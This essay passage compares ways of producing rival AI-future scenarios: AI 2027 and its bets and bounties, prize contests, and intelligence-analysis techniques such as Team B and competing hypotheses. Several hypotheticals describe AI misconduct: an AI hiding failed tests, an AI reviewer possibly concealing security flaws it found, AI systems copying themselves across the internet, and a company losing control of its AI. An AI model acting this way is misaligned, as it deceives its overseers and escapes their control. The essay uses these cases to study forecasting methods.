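Wei Dai's question is an example of a check that the AI 2027 team later recommended for policy proposals. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), the AI Futures Project asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. The writer should keep asking what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. If an actor in the story ignores an obvious opportunity, the writer has to explain why.

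Some proposals turn out to have little content. Someone may call for "democratic, multinational" development of advanced AI and then find, when they try to describe it, that they don't know who would decide what. Other proposals stop too early. A plan to beat China to human-level AI has to cover the following year, when China launches a crash programme and the winner must decide what to do with its lead. A plan to retrain office workers for manual jobs has to cover what they will do when AI systems learn to control robots. And a story about an international treaty often depends on governments not looking for ways to cheat, even though the same governments were racing each other earlier.

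The project's best evidence for the method comes from its own work. While drafting its next scenario, the team wanted the United States and China to pause AI development before either had an AI system that could outdo the best human programmers. They realised that each country would need a way to check that the other had stopped, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and gave verification technology a higher priority in their policy work. Veld reports a similar change of mind. The treaty in his scenario works only because people had already invested in ways of monitoring AI chips, and writing it made him think that such work matters more. Both accounts come from people who like the method, but both are specific about which belief changed and which problem in the story changed it.

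Scrutiny can also show that people arguing about a policy agree on what it would do in each possible future and disagree only about which future is coming. The project's example is a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause. In the autumn of AI 2027, such a law achieves almost nothing, because OpenBrain is choosing between losing control of Agent-4 and losing its lead to China, and a lawsuit would come too late to affect either. A supporter of the law can answer that they are worried about criminals misusing AI in a world where courts still work and companies still fear them.

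A reader of the proposal objected that the equilibrium test fails for leaders like Donald Trump, who may act on impulse or pride against their country's interests. Under the project's rules, writers can include actors who behave unwisely, but should state the reason. That is a fair answer for a single decision. But if a story depends on a president behaving sensibly for two years, checking the president's incentives will not reveal the weakness, because they all favour behaving sensibly. Harms had already criticised AI 2027 for expecting basically sane and predictable AI policy from the Trump administration.

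Stories have drawbacks that lists of arguments do not. A scenario doesn't show which parts its writer is sure about or which details the conclusion depends on, so a debate can get stuck on trivia. The list of consequences and new assumptions helps with this, but it helps less with the false confidence that writers can gain from working out a story in detail.

### Premises that every branch shares

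The main weakness of branches written by one team is that scrutiny is much less likely to reveal a belief everyone on the team holds than a flaw a writer can see. In AI 2027, the leading company's AI systems make its algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster in early 2026, 3 times faster by January 2027, 10 times by June and 50 times by September, all before the story splits into two endings. Even in the slowdown ending, the deliberately limited system that replaces Agent-4 makes research 20 times faster. Someone who thinks the speedup will never exceed 3 times won't find the future they expect in either ending.

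Later work by the same team keeps this premise. Veld also keeps the dates. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030, so this story also assumes that AI could progress very fast. AI 2027 and these two later works explore many disagreements among people who expect AI to speed up research enormously, but they hardly address the disagreement between those people and everyone else.

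That larger disagreement is the one most sceptics care about. When the AI Futures Project invited critics to bet against AI 2027, it found that most of the offers depended on whether there would be an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress driven by AIs doing AI research, in 2027 or 2028. The joint statement in Asterisk describes the same disagreement between the AI 2027 team and Narayanan and Kapoor.

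Similar endings from one team are therefore weak evidence that the future will turn out that way. Veld was surprised that his story, after a very different middle, finished much like the slowdown ending, with a jointly designed AI system enforcing a treaty. He had tried two other endings and run into problems with both. Because he had borrowed the treaty system from AI 2027, he couldn't tell whether he had found something true about the world or had just run out of ideas.

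Scenario planners can make the disputed premise one of their axes, as the Centre for Future Generations did with automated AI research, though its scenarios also differ in many other ways. Outsiders can also write rival scenarios, and the AI 2027 team offered prizes for them. Or a single team can write two scenarios that diverge at the disputed premise.

### A worked pair on research bottlenecks

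The software engineer Steve Newman made the sceptic's case against AI 2027 with Amdahl's law from computer science. Under this law, the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole. If 1% of the work can't go any faster, the whole process can never run more than 100 times faster, however quickly the other 99% gets done. Newman calculated that AI 2027 requires AI research to run about 250 times faster, and he thought at least one part of it would fail to keep up.

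The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that once AI systems are better than the best people at every research task, no task remains that only people can do. Computing power is still a limit, because researchers have to test ideas on chips. Greenblatt thinks that much better judgement about which experiments to run could make a fixed amount of computing more than 100 times as useful. The AI Futures Project endorsed this reply. AI 2027 already contains a version of the argument. In March 2027, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times, makes progress only four times faster. Progress becomes 50 times faster only when Agent-4 is also better than any human at choosing experiments, and even then the shortage of chips limits it.

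So Ruth and Omar can write a pair of scenarios that differ in how much computing each advance needs once AI systems choose the experiments. Both begin in January 2028, when the leading company's AI systems can do everything its researchers do, 50 times faster. Until then, the company had worked on one advance at a time, and each had taken 100 days: 80 for thinking and coding, and 20 for running experiments on the company's chips. A human safety team takes three weeks to review each advance. A rival company is six months behind.

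In Ruth's story, the AI systems choose experiments so well that each advance needs a twentieth of the computing. The thinking takes 1.6 days and the experiments take one, so an advance arrives every 2.6 days and research runs about 38 times faster. By the end of April the company has made more advances than it would previously have made in 12 years. By the time the safety team finishes its first review, eight more advances have arrived. The board is worried about the rival, so it lets the AI systems keep building on unchecked work. By the autumn no one at the company can explain how its newest system works.

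In Omar's story, the AI systems choose experiments no better than people did. The thinking still takes 1.6 days, but the experiments take 20, so an advance arrives every 21.6 days and research runs about 4.6 times faster. The company orders more chips and waits for the factories to make them. The safety team barely keeps up, and in June it finds a system that has been hiding failed tests. The company spends two months fixing the problem, and its customers hardly notice.

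The speed of research and the backlog of reviews follow from the arithmetic, but the board's decision in Ruth's story is a new assumption. Omar could accept everything up to the end of April and still insist that the board would stop and wait for the reviews. He and Ruth should then write another pair of scenarios about boards. The discovery in June is also a new assumption, because a review that finishes on time can still miss a deception, and Ruth might say that the safety team would have found nothing.

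The pair also gives them a smaller question to argue about. They originally disagreed about whether AI would make research at least ten times faster, which here means an advance every ten days. Thinking takes 1.6 of those days, leaving 8.4 for experiments that used to take 20. The AI systems would therefore have to get the same results with about 42% of the computing, a much smaller improvement than the one in Ruth's story. If the chips had already been busy day and night with several projects, faster thinking would not help, and the AI systems would have to get the same results with 10% of the computing. Ruth and Omar can now look for evidence about how busy the chips are and how much computing good judgement saves.

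The pair of scenarios can't help a sceptic who rejects its starting point. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of AI 2027 doubted that automation would speed up research by orders of magnitude, because good engineers can already turn a clear idea into working code within hours. On this view, research is limited by a shortage of good ideas, which the AI systems of the time were bad at producing. Ruth and Omar's list of shared facts assumes that the AI systems have good ideas from the first day, so a pair for this commenter would have to begin earlier, while people still choose what to try.

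## Open calls, bounties and contests for rival scenarios

Someone who wants scenarios from outside their own circle can publish an open call and offer money for entries. The organiser then has to decide what to pay for, who judges, what makes an entry good and what entrants must reveal about their own beliefs.

Suppose Ruth publishes her story and offers $2,500 for the best reply. If she rewards the best-written story, Omar can win by describing a future he doesn't expect. If she rewards a reply that changes her mind, he will attack whichever of her beliefs looks weakest, even if he disagrees with her for another reason. If she offers to bet, she learns roughly what odds he gives one event. To find their cruxes, she needs him to name the first assumption in her story that he rejects and say how far his 3% depends on it, which most organisers have not asked entrants to do.

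### The AI 2027 bets and bounties

The AI 2027 team's prizes for rival scenarios were part of a larger programme. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists four offers:

- $100 for finding an error
- at least $250 for changing the team's mind about an important forecast, enough that they would have written the scenario substantially differently
- $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario
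- a bet with anyone who disagrees with a forecast

The page gives three earlier scenarios as examples of "high-quality" work that would have qualified, including *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. A sceptic who saw that title could reasonably conclude that the judges wanted something other than a sceptic's scenario.

Very few people tried for the $2,500. About a month after the launch, Kokotajlo ranked *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025) highest among the entries. It keeps most of AI 2027's technical assumptions but changes the politics. A trade war grows into a depression that ruins many AI companies. In late 2026 China invades Taiwan, and engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, destroy their own factory to keep it out of Chinese hands. Replacements will take more than four years to build, so AI companies can't get much more computing power, and superhuman AI does not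 arrive this decade. Yitz did not think this was the most likely future, but offered it to readers who thought AI 2027 was inevitable.

The AI Futures Project replied that this could well happen, and that the chance of at least one such shock was partly why its median date for advanced AI was later than its modal date. So the organiser and the leading entrant hardly disagreed. Kokotajlo still didn't award the prize, mainly because the story stopped in 2027. He asked Yitz to continue it to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and to say how things would end for humanity. A story about a delay does leave out what happens afterwards, but the page had not told entrants how far to go, and someone who expects AI to spread slowly for fifty years may not think there is an ending to describe.

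No public record shows that anyone has received the $2,500. No headline on the AI Futures Project's blog between June 2025 and January 2026 announces a winner. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander presented the team's next major scenario, AI 2040. He challenged opponents to think through what the government would do instead once a crisis came, but did not mention a prize.

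The bounty for errors had a clearer result. The pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the model behind AI 2027's dates. Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, awarded titotal $500 for finding several mistakes, including a publicised graph that misrepresented the model's typical output. They thought the critique too weak to overturn their main conclusion, but Lifland later added that the corrections might move their median date significantly, which is the sort of change the $250 offer was meant for. Organisers who have to rerun a model to find out whether a critic has changed their minds should do so before settling the payment.

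The project has also tried supervised writing. MATS's *AI Futures Project* page, which advertises places on a research training programme, invites applicants to write branches of AI 2027 in which an important variable changes. A mentor can make sure writers finish the story and state what they changed. But people who apply to work with the team probably share more of its premises than its critics do.

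### What the bets revealed

The first two bets that the AI Futures Project confirmed were small. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI systems would not reach AI 2027's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kulveit pays $800 if AI 2027 has matched the older scenario's accuracy by April 2028, and receives $100 if it hasn't.

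These odds make sense for Kulveit only if he gives AI 2027 less than a one-in-nine chance of matching the older story. In the project's own post, the writer complained that the team was practically giving him money, and so apparently thought the chance was even lower. The bet shows a disagreement within the team as well as one with Kulveit. It doesn't show which of the scenario's predictions he expects to fail, and a panel has to compare two long stories to settle it. The possible judges include the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and the three best AI systems available at the time.

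The other offers were mostly about the intelligence explosion, and the team learned more from them about its critics' doubts than it did from the scenario prize. But they may make those doubts look bigger than they are, because dates are easy to bet on. More bets on the same question would add very little. If ten sceptics each bet $100 against an explosion, the team wins or loses $1,000 on a single event, and nobody learns whether the ten have the same reasons.

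The project therefore asked for conditional bets of the form "if there's an intelligence explosion in 2027–28, X will happen". The two sides would normally call off the bet if the condition failed. Harms, who doubted that one American company would lead, could bet that the company's lead would be under two months when the explosion began.

Other claims in the scenario don't depend much on the explosion, and people can bet on some of them without agreeing about superintelligence. One is the team's forecast that only 4% of people would name AI as the most important problem in Gallup's 2027 poll. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the team underestimated how angry the public would be about AI systems that can hack, but the team stood by its forecast.

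One of the most useful disagreements came from an essay that was not entered for a prize. Anton Leicht argued that AI progress will slow as AI becomes more important, partly because chips that serve customers can't be used for research, and partly because the public will turn against AI. The project replied that in its scenario, companies do most of the work in private, before releasing much of it. Leicht had anticipated this reply and argued that investors would keep paying only if they saw fast, successful products. The project expected the intelligence explosion to take about a year and thought private demonstrations would satisfy investors for that long. Leicht and the team could therefore look for evidence on whether investors would fund a year of mostly unreleased research, a much narrower question than whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

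### Paying for a change of mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund connected to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered far more money for arguments than the AI 2027 team later offered for stories. It published its estimates and the thresholds at which it would pay $500,000:

| Claim | Estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If people develop AGI by 2070, loss of control over it kills humanity or drastically limits its future | 15% | 7% | 35% |
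| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

An analysis that moved either of the first two estimates to below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. The estimates were those of Nick Beckstead, who worked at the fund, so entrants knew whose mind they had to change and by how much. Critics of AI 2027 have no such target, because the $250 award depends on what the team would have written.

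The fund judged the entries itself, but it recognised that entrants might not trust people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on the subject. It planned a second panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, who would read some of the entries independently. If they thought the fund had wrongly refused one of the largest prizes, the entrant would receive at least $200,000. FTX filed for bankruptcy before the deadline, so nobody found out how well this would have worked, and Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay any prizes.

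The foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran a successor contest in 2023 without the thresholds. Each essay had to address one question, and the judges looked for considerations that changed their beliefs about it, according to the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Schukraft reports 135 submissions and six winners in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The winners shared $225,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023).

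Most of the winning essays gave reasons to worry less or to expect AI later. One argued from financial market data that investors were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years. Another estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI system would by default pretend to share its developers' goals. So judges with a strong view can reward people who oppose it. But Schukraft does not say how much any judge's estimate changed, and adds that the judges sometimes liked an essay for arguing clearly for a conclusion they rejected. Outside the contest, the foundation also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament the institute had run in 2022, which Schukraft calls the best recent challenge to the foundation's views on AI.

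### Contests with a fixed premise

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* announced a 2022 contest in which every entrant had to describe a 2045 that met the same conditions. AGI has existed for at least five years, there has been no major war, the future looks bright, and the United States, the European Union and China are in uneasy balance. Each entry included a timeline with events and statistics for each year from 2022, two short stories, an original piece of art, music or video, and answers to set questions, such as how the world had avoided an AI arms race. The institute wanted to counter the mostly dystopian futures in the media.

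Shared rules make entries easy to compare, but they exclude people who find the rules implausible. One commenter on the announcement expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, so he or she thought no plausible story could follow the rules. Kokotajlo, also commenting, warned that entrants would "fiddle with the knobs" to reach a happy ending, by assuming slow progress or easy alignment, which policymakers can't choose. He compared this to asking people in January 2020 for hopeful stories about COVID and getting stories in which the virus isn't very infectious. He advised the institute to have entrants start with a realistic future and then describe actions that would improve it.

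He was at least partly right. On a Future of Life Institute podcast about the entries, one entrant said their best guess was that progress would be much slower than in their story, and called it "extremely contrived" that people in the story handle AGI well enough to survive. A finalist admitted to "playing on easy mode" by making better institutions seem effortless to introduce. Entries like these can still help people find cruxes if the writers list the assumptions they adjusted. If someone can reach a good ending only by assuming that AGI arrives slowly, how fast it arrives is probably a crux for them.

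In 2026, GPU World's contest *What if the world had one GPU per person?* offered $100,000 for stories or essays about a world closer to the one some sceptics expect. In that world, the best AI stops improving on 1 September 2026 but keeps getting cheaper, and by 2040 everyone on Earth has constant access to a system as good as the best of 2026. Entries closed on 31 October, and the organisers plan to announce the winners in December. If Ruth and Omar both entered, their stories would assume equally capable AI, so they could see whether they also disagree about how quickly hospitals and banks would adopt it. However, the organisers accept fiction, so a winner need not expect any of the events in their story.

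### Paying for comments

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, commissioned two scenarios itself. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed experts and wrote a report on each. In one, people get most of the benefits of AGI from powerful tools that have little ability to act on their own. In the other, many independent groups develop technology, with an emphasis on defence. The institute presented both as starting points for critique, not as predictions. The forecasting site Metaculus posted questions about milestones in both scenarios, and the eight people who wrote the best comments shared $5,000.

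Someone who thinks companies would abandon tools in favor of autonomous systems can say so in a comment at the milestone where they expect this to happen, without writing a whole story. But the institute chose both futures, and a comment can't show what the critic expects instead. According to *AI Pathways*, the comment prize ended in November 2025 but the questions stay open until 2030, so the judges had to decide which comments were insightful before most of the answers were known.

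RAND and Metaculus ran a contest on 21 policy questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon. They awarded prizes for accurate forecasts and for comments that identified an important driver of an outcome and explained how it should affect the forecast. Such a comment contains most of the elements of a crux. Only two of the six people who won comment prizes were among the top five for accuracy, and the person who earned the most for comments, $1,600 for 13 of them, was not. An organiser who pays only for accuracy may therefore miss some of the best explanations.

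### Signs that a contest is failing

If entrants share the organiser's outlook, their stories keep the original scenario's premises and diverge from it late. Besides Yitz, several people who responded to AI 2027 wrote this kind of story. Alvin Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* branches off in mid-2026, when AI systems start copying themselves across the internet. About a million are running by early 2027, but the story still ends with superintelligence governed by a treaty. *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline* follows the race ending until early 2028. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms says he is more worried than the scenario's writers because he finds the slowdown ending even less realistic than he thinks they do.

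Some writers of rival scenarios had already helped with the original. The AI 2027 website thanks Ånestrand for reviewing a draft and links to another branch by David Abecassis, who gave early feedback. The worldbuilding contest attracted insiders too: CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) reports that a team including its own researchers, who study risks to human survival, won a second prize. An organiser can check whether the entrants' views are too similar by listing when each entry departs from the original story and what probability its writer gives on the ultimate question. However varied their stories are, if all the entrants put the chance of catastrophe between 15% and 40%, Omar's view is missing.

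Judges who are also a party to the dispute may prefer entries that correct a date or a parameter without threatening their conclusion. Ruth would see this if every winner moved her timeline by a year or two but left her 20% unchanged. She could also award the prize to an entry that impresses her because it says what she already suspected.

Prizes can reward vividness too. Existential Hope, the programme behind the Foresight reports, ran a $10,000 challenge in 2026 for hopeful AI futures, with separate $1,000 prizes for the best visuals and the most inspiring vision. It also offered $10,000 that year for short media about a hopeful future, with judging criteria that include "meme potential". These are reasonable ways to spread hopeful ideas, but in a search for cruxes the same criteria would produce winning entries with memorable characters and few events that anyone could check.

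It is harder to notice that convinced sceptics are missing, because people who decline to enter don't appear among the entries. A larger prize would not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to this kind of scenario writing. Ruth could read forty entries and conclude that nobody has a good case for 3%, when the people who hold that view had refused to enter. The only way for her to find out whether they refused is to invite particular people and record their replies.

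### Rules for a contest between opponents

Suppose Ruth has $20,000 and wants to avoid these problems. She could use the following rules, which are untested:

1. Ruth invites six people who put the chance of catastrophe below 5%, and pays each of them $1,500 to take part, whether or not they win. She publishes the number who refuse and, with permission, their reasons.
2. Anyone else may compete for two prizes of $2,500.
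3. An entry can be a story, or a copy of Ruth's scenario with notes that mark the first event the entrant rejects and explain what would happen instead. Someone who thinks in slow causes may describe those causes and the range of results they allow.
4. Every entry begins with a one-page sheet. The entrant names the first assumption of Ruth's that they reject, writes the sentence that should replace it, and estimates the chance of catastrophe if each is true. Anyone who objects to probabilities can describe the evidence that would change their mind.
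5. The entrant says whether the account is their best guess, and if not, which conditions they changed to make it work.
6. Stories run to 2040 and to no more than 3,000 words, without pictures. An entrant who stops earlier explains why nothing after that date would matter to the dispute.
7. Ruth chooses one judge, Omar chooses another, and those two choose a third. They score the sheets before they read any stories. A sheet scores well if it names a checkable claim on which Ruth and the entrant disagree, and if the answer would substantially change at least one person's estimate.
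8. Ruth publishes her own estimates before and after reading the entries, but they don't affect the prizes. She also publishes every payment and the judges' reasons.

Parts of this have precedents. Each scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* has a section on its assumptions. Lifland told AXRP that AI 2027's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, which is the sort of information the fifth rule requires.

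The rules also reduce the cost of judging, which can be high. Manifund's *Contest for better short timeline AGI safety plans*, a funding proposal, assumes 100 entries, 45 minutes for each, and three to five reviewers paid $50 an hour. That comes to $11,250 to $18,750, although the proposal gives $18,000 to $25,000. If Ruth receives 40 entries and pays the same rate, three judges can each spend 15 minutes on every sheet for $1,500 in total, then 45 minutes on each of the ten best for another $1,125. After the fees and prizes, she has $3,375 left, enough to pay $100 for each error that readers find in her story and to reward good comments on the winning entries.

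## Assigning people to argue the other side: lessons from intelligence analysis

Ruth's contest may not attract anyone whose estimate is 3%. She could then ask a colleague, Lena, to write the scenario Omar would have written, even though Lena's own estimate is 18%. Intelligence agencies have given people assignments like this for decades, because their analysts sometimes all agree on a wrong answer.

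On 6 October 1973 the CIA wrote in its daily bulletin that for Syria's president "a military adventure now would be suicidal". Syria and Egypt attacked Israel the same day. In *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, Marchio (2023) reports that William Colby, the director of central intelligence, accepted that the agencies had failed more in interpreting facts than in collecting them. Colby asked his staff for a way to challenge every consensus automatically, and they worked on it for about a year. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on their proposal, but the agencies later adopted several techniques with the same purpose.

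### Ways to appoint an opponent

The US government's *Tradecraft Primer* of 2009, which the CIA publishes, describes these techniques step by step. In devil's advocacy, one person or a small group takes a judgement that nearly everyone accepts and builds the best case against it. The advocate writes down the assumptions behind the judgement, looks for the weakest, and searches for evidence colleagues have overlooked. In 1986, for example, when most observers thought an Iranian victory over Iraq would threaten American interests, a CIA office sent the director a paper arguing that victory could make Iran more moderate and bring Saudi Arabia closer to the United States.

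Competing teams, which the Primer calls Team A/Team B, are useful when analysts already hold two strong views on a question. Each team studies the same information and writes a case that states its assumptions, evidence and logic. The teams then debate in front of colleagues from neither team, who judge which parts of each case hold up.

A red team tries to reason as a particular adversary would. Its members need to know the adversary's culture and circumstances, and they often write in the first person, as if advising that adversary's leader. People also use the name more loosely. Two days after the September 11 attacks, the director of central intelligence ordered the creation of the CIA's Red Cell, a small unit that writes memos meant to provoke thought, whether or not they describe an adversary.

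Alternative futures analysis resembles the scenario planners' method of crossing two critical uncertainties. The Primer adds a list of signposts, which are events that would show which future was approaching. A manager can assign each future to a different group, so that someone has to make the unwelcome one plausible.

If Lena played devil's advocate, she would write an attack on Ruth's 20%, perhaps using arguments that Omar thinks are poor. In a red team exercise, she would instead try to reproduce Omar's own reasoning, including the parts she finds unconvincing. The red team exercise suits Ruth better because she wants to know why Omar disagrees with her.

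### A small evidence matrix

Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method in which one person considers several explanations at once. Suppose a company finds three security flaws in code that its AI system reviewed, but no record that the system reported them. The system may have hidden the flaws or missed them, or the logging software may have lost its reports.

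An analyst writes these explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then estimates for each cell how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true. In this example, a likelihood below 50% counts as a conflict.

| Evidence | Hid them | Missed them | Reports lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system reported harder flaws elsewhere | 80% | 40% (conflict) | 80% |
| All three flaws are in the safety team's code | 60% | 20% (conflict) | 20% (conflict) |
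| Earlier tests found no deception | 40% (conflict) | 90% | 90% |
| Its other reports from that day reached the log | 90% | 90% | 30% (conflict) |
| A customer found the flaws a week later | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The customer's discovery is equally likely under every explanation, so the analyst deletes that row. The analyst then counts only conflicts, because evidence that fits a favourite explanation often fits its rivals too. "Hid them" has one conflict and the others have two each, so it ranks as the most likely. The analyst also checks how much the result depends on any one row. Without the row about the safety team's code, each explanation has one conflict, so the accusation of deception depends on what may be a coincidence.

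Counting conflicts also ignores how common each explanation is to begin with. Suppose the company has investigated 100 earlier cases of this kind and found that the system missed the flaws in 80, the software lost the reports in 18, and the system hid the flaws in 2. If the pieces of evidence are independent, the analyst can multiply each starting share by the four percentages in its column:

- Hid them: 0.02 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.0035
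- Missed them: 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.0518
- Reports lost: 0.18 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.0078

Dividing each result by the total of all three gives about 5%, 82% and 12%. The evidence more than doubles the chance that the system hid the flaws, but that explanation, which the matrix ranked first, is still the least likely of the three.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly chose half of the analysts to train in the method for half a day and then use it. Every analyst had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as his language. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, which has a 46% chance by a calculation like the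 one above.

The training made almost no difference to accuracy. Among the trained analysts, 36% chose the right tribe, compared with 33% of the untrained, and guessing would have given 25%. Only 12% of the trained analysts used the population shares, compared with 52% of the untrained. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the method's central rule of counting only conflicts, and nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table. The trained analysts did better at some parts of the job. Fifteen checked whether their answer would survive a change in assumptions, compared with one untrained analyst.

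The experiment had 25 people in each group, so it might not have detected a moderate benefit. The task also listed all four tribes, so it didn't test whether the method helps people think of an explanation they would have overlooked, which may be the method's main use. Still, the result gives Ruth no reason to rely on a matrix to decide who is right.

She and Omar could use one to find where they differ, by filling in the same table separately and then discussing the cells where their answers differ most. Heuer thought the method would help groups in this way, but Dhami and colleagues found little evidence that it does. They cite a study of nine three-person student groups, all of which used a shared version of the method. Every kind of group gave too much weight to the explanation it had favoured first, but the groups whose members began with similar beliefs did so more. The study is tiny,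 but it suggests that including people who disagree may matter more than using the table.

### Team A and Team B

The best-known case of assigning people to argue the other side took place in 1976, when outside experts challenged the US government's estimate of Soviet nuclear strength. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the official estimates had been too low for years, and in August 1975 it asked President Ford for a "competitive analysis". CIA director William Colby put the board off, but it asked again in April 1976, and his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

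The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability and Objectives* (1978) describes three B Teams, which studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, Soviet air defences and Soviet strategic objectives. Members of the advisory board helped choose the experts, who could examine the same data as the government's analysts. The "A Team" consisted of analysts from across the government who had already begun that year's regular estimate, and was not assembled to match the B Teams. Their estimate covered far more than the B Teams' questions, and they disagreed with one another about many of those questions.

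The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the team on objectives, which is the one people usually mean by "Team B". According to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), those present included Paul Wolfowitz, later a deputy secretary of defense, and General Daniel Graham. While working for Colby in 1974, Graham had tried out a devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts and asked how to make the role permanent.

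Team B argued in the CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976) that official analysts judged Soviet forces by an American idea, mutual assured destruction, under which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Team B believed that Soviet leaders rejected this idea and were building forces that could fight, survive and win a nuclear war.

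The two technical teams worked well with the government's analysts, and the committee found that both sides learned something. The argument about objectives went badly. The agencies sent fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate outsiders, and Team B spent much of its effort criticising old estimates instead of writing an alternative to the new one, as it had been asked to do. Someone then leaked the dispute to the press. The committee concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome, because the members represented only part of the range of expert opinion.

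The committee deliberately did not ask who was right about the Soviet Union. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without asking whether it was accurate. Later evidence undercut several of Team B's claims. The team expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. Team B also found no sign that the Soviet navy had deployed a way of detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that this might mean the navy had deployed one in secret. On that reasoning, even a failure to find such a system could not count against the team's view. After the Cold War, interviews with former Soviet officials for a Pentagon study suggested that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated Moscow's fear of an American first strike.

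Team B's defenders have a reasonable point about the estimates it attacked. Wallop recalled that analysts had first predicted that the Soviet Union would not try to match the number of American missiles, and then that it would probably not greatly exceed it, but it did both. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it sensible to pick people who disagreed with the estimates, since the aim was to find out why they had been wrong. He added that by 1978 Team B's view had gone "from heresy to respectability", although that does not show it was true. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the report, defends it on method because Team B criticised the habit of studying each Soviet weapons programme in isolation, and American analysts still do this.

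Senator Gary Hart saw the exercise as political pressure on the agencies to make their estimate bleaker. Paul Warnke, an arms control official quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, thought it obvious that an independent panel could achieve nothing useful on Soviet objectives. The success of the technical teams fits Warnke's view, but they also had different members and worked without publicity, so it is hard to tell whether their subject, their members or the lack of publicity explains their success.

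### Choosing a rival for its conclusion

Moynihan was right that a rival team has to disagree with somebody. If Ruth wants the best case for 3%, she should ask people who find 3% believable. But she can't treat their conclusion as evidence, because she knew it when she hired them. She can learn only from the assumptions they needed, the evidence they found and the objections they could not answer.

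A single rival can also make the original view look like the opposite extreme. The government's analysts in 1976 held many different opinions, but next to Team B they looked like doves. Suppose Ruth commissions one rival scenario, from people who put the chance of catastrophe at 70%. Her 20% would then look optimistic, and Omar's 3% would drop out of the discussion. In 2005, a presidential commission on the failure to assess Iraq's weapons correctly wanted the agencies to appoint official contrarians, but said that they must not always take the harder line, as Team B had. Ruth could commission one scenario from people well above her estimate and one from people well below it.

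### Experiments on assigned dissent

The earliest experiments compared different instructions for arguing. In one of the best known, which Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan published in 1986, groups of business students recommended a strategy for a company. Some groups used devil's advocacy, with half the members making a recommendation and the other half criticising it. Others used dialectical inquiry, in which the second half had to build a rival recommendation on the opposite of the first half's assumptions. The remaining groups talked until they agreed.

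Judges rated the recommendations from dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy above those from consensus. Dialectical inquiry also brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. This is encouraging for anyone who writes rival scenarios, since dialectical inquiry requires a complete alternative, whereas devil's advocacy requires only objections. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again.

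Charles Schwenk combined the results of such experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. Decision-makers did better with devil's advocacy than with a single expert's advice, but dialectical inquiry had no clear advantage over either. So there is fairly good evidence that criticism helps, and weaker evidence that a complete counter-plan helps more.

In these experiments, everyone who argued the opposing side was playing a part. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth studied whether it matters if the dissenter is sincere. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two others also favoured a low payment. In some groups, a third person argued for a high one. Some participants believed this was the person's real opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's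 advocate. The experimenters had written the arguments in advance and used the same ones in both conditions. Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts. Those who had heard a devil's advocate mainly produced new support for the view they already held.

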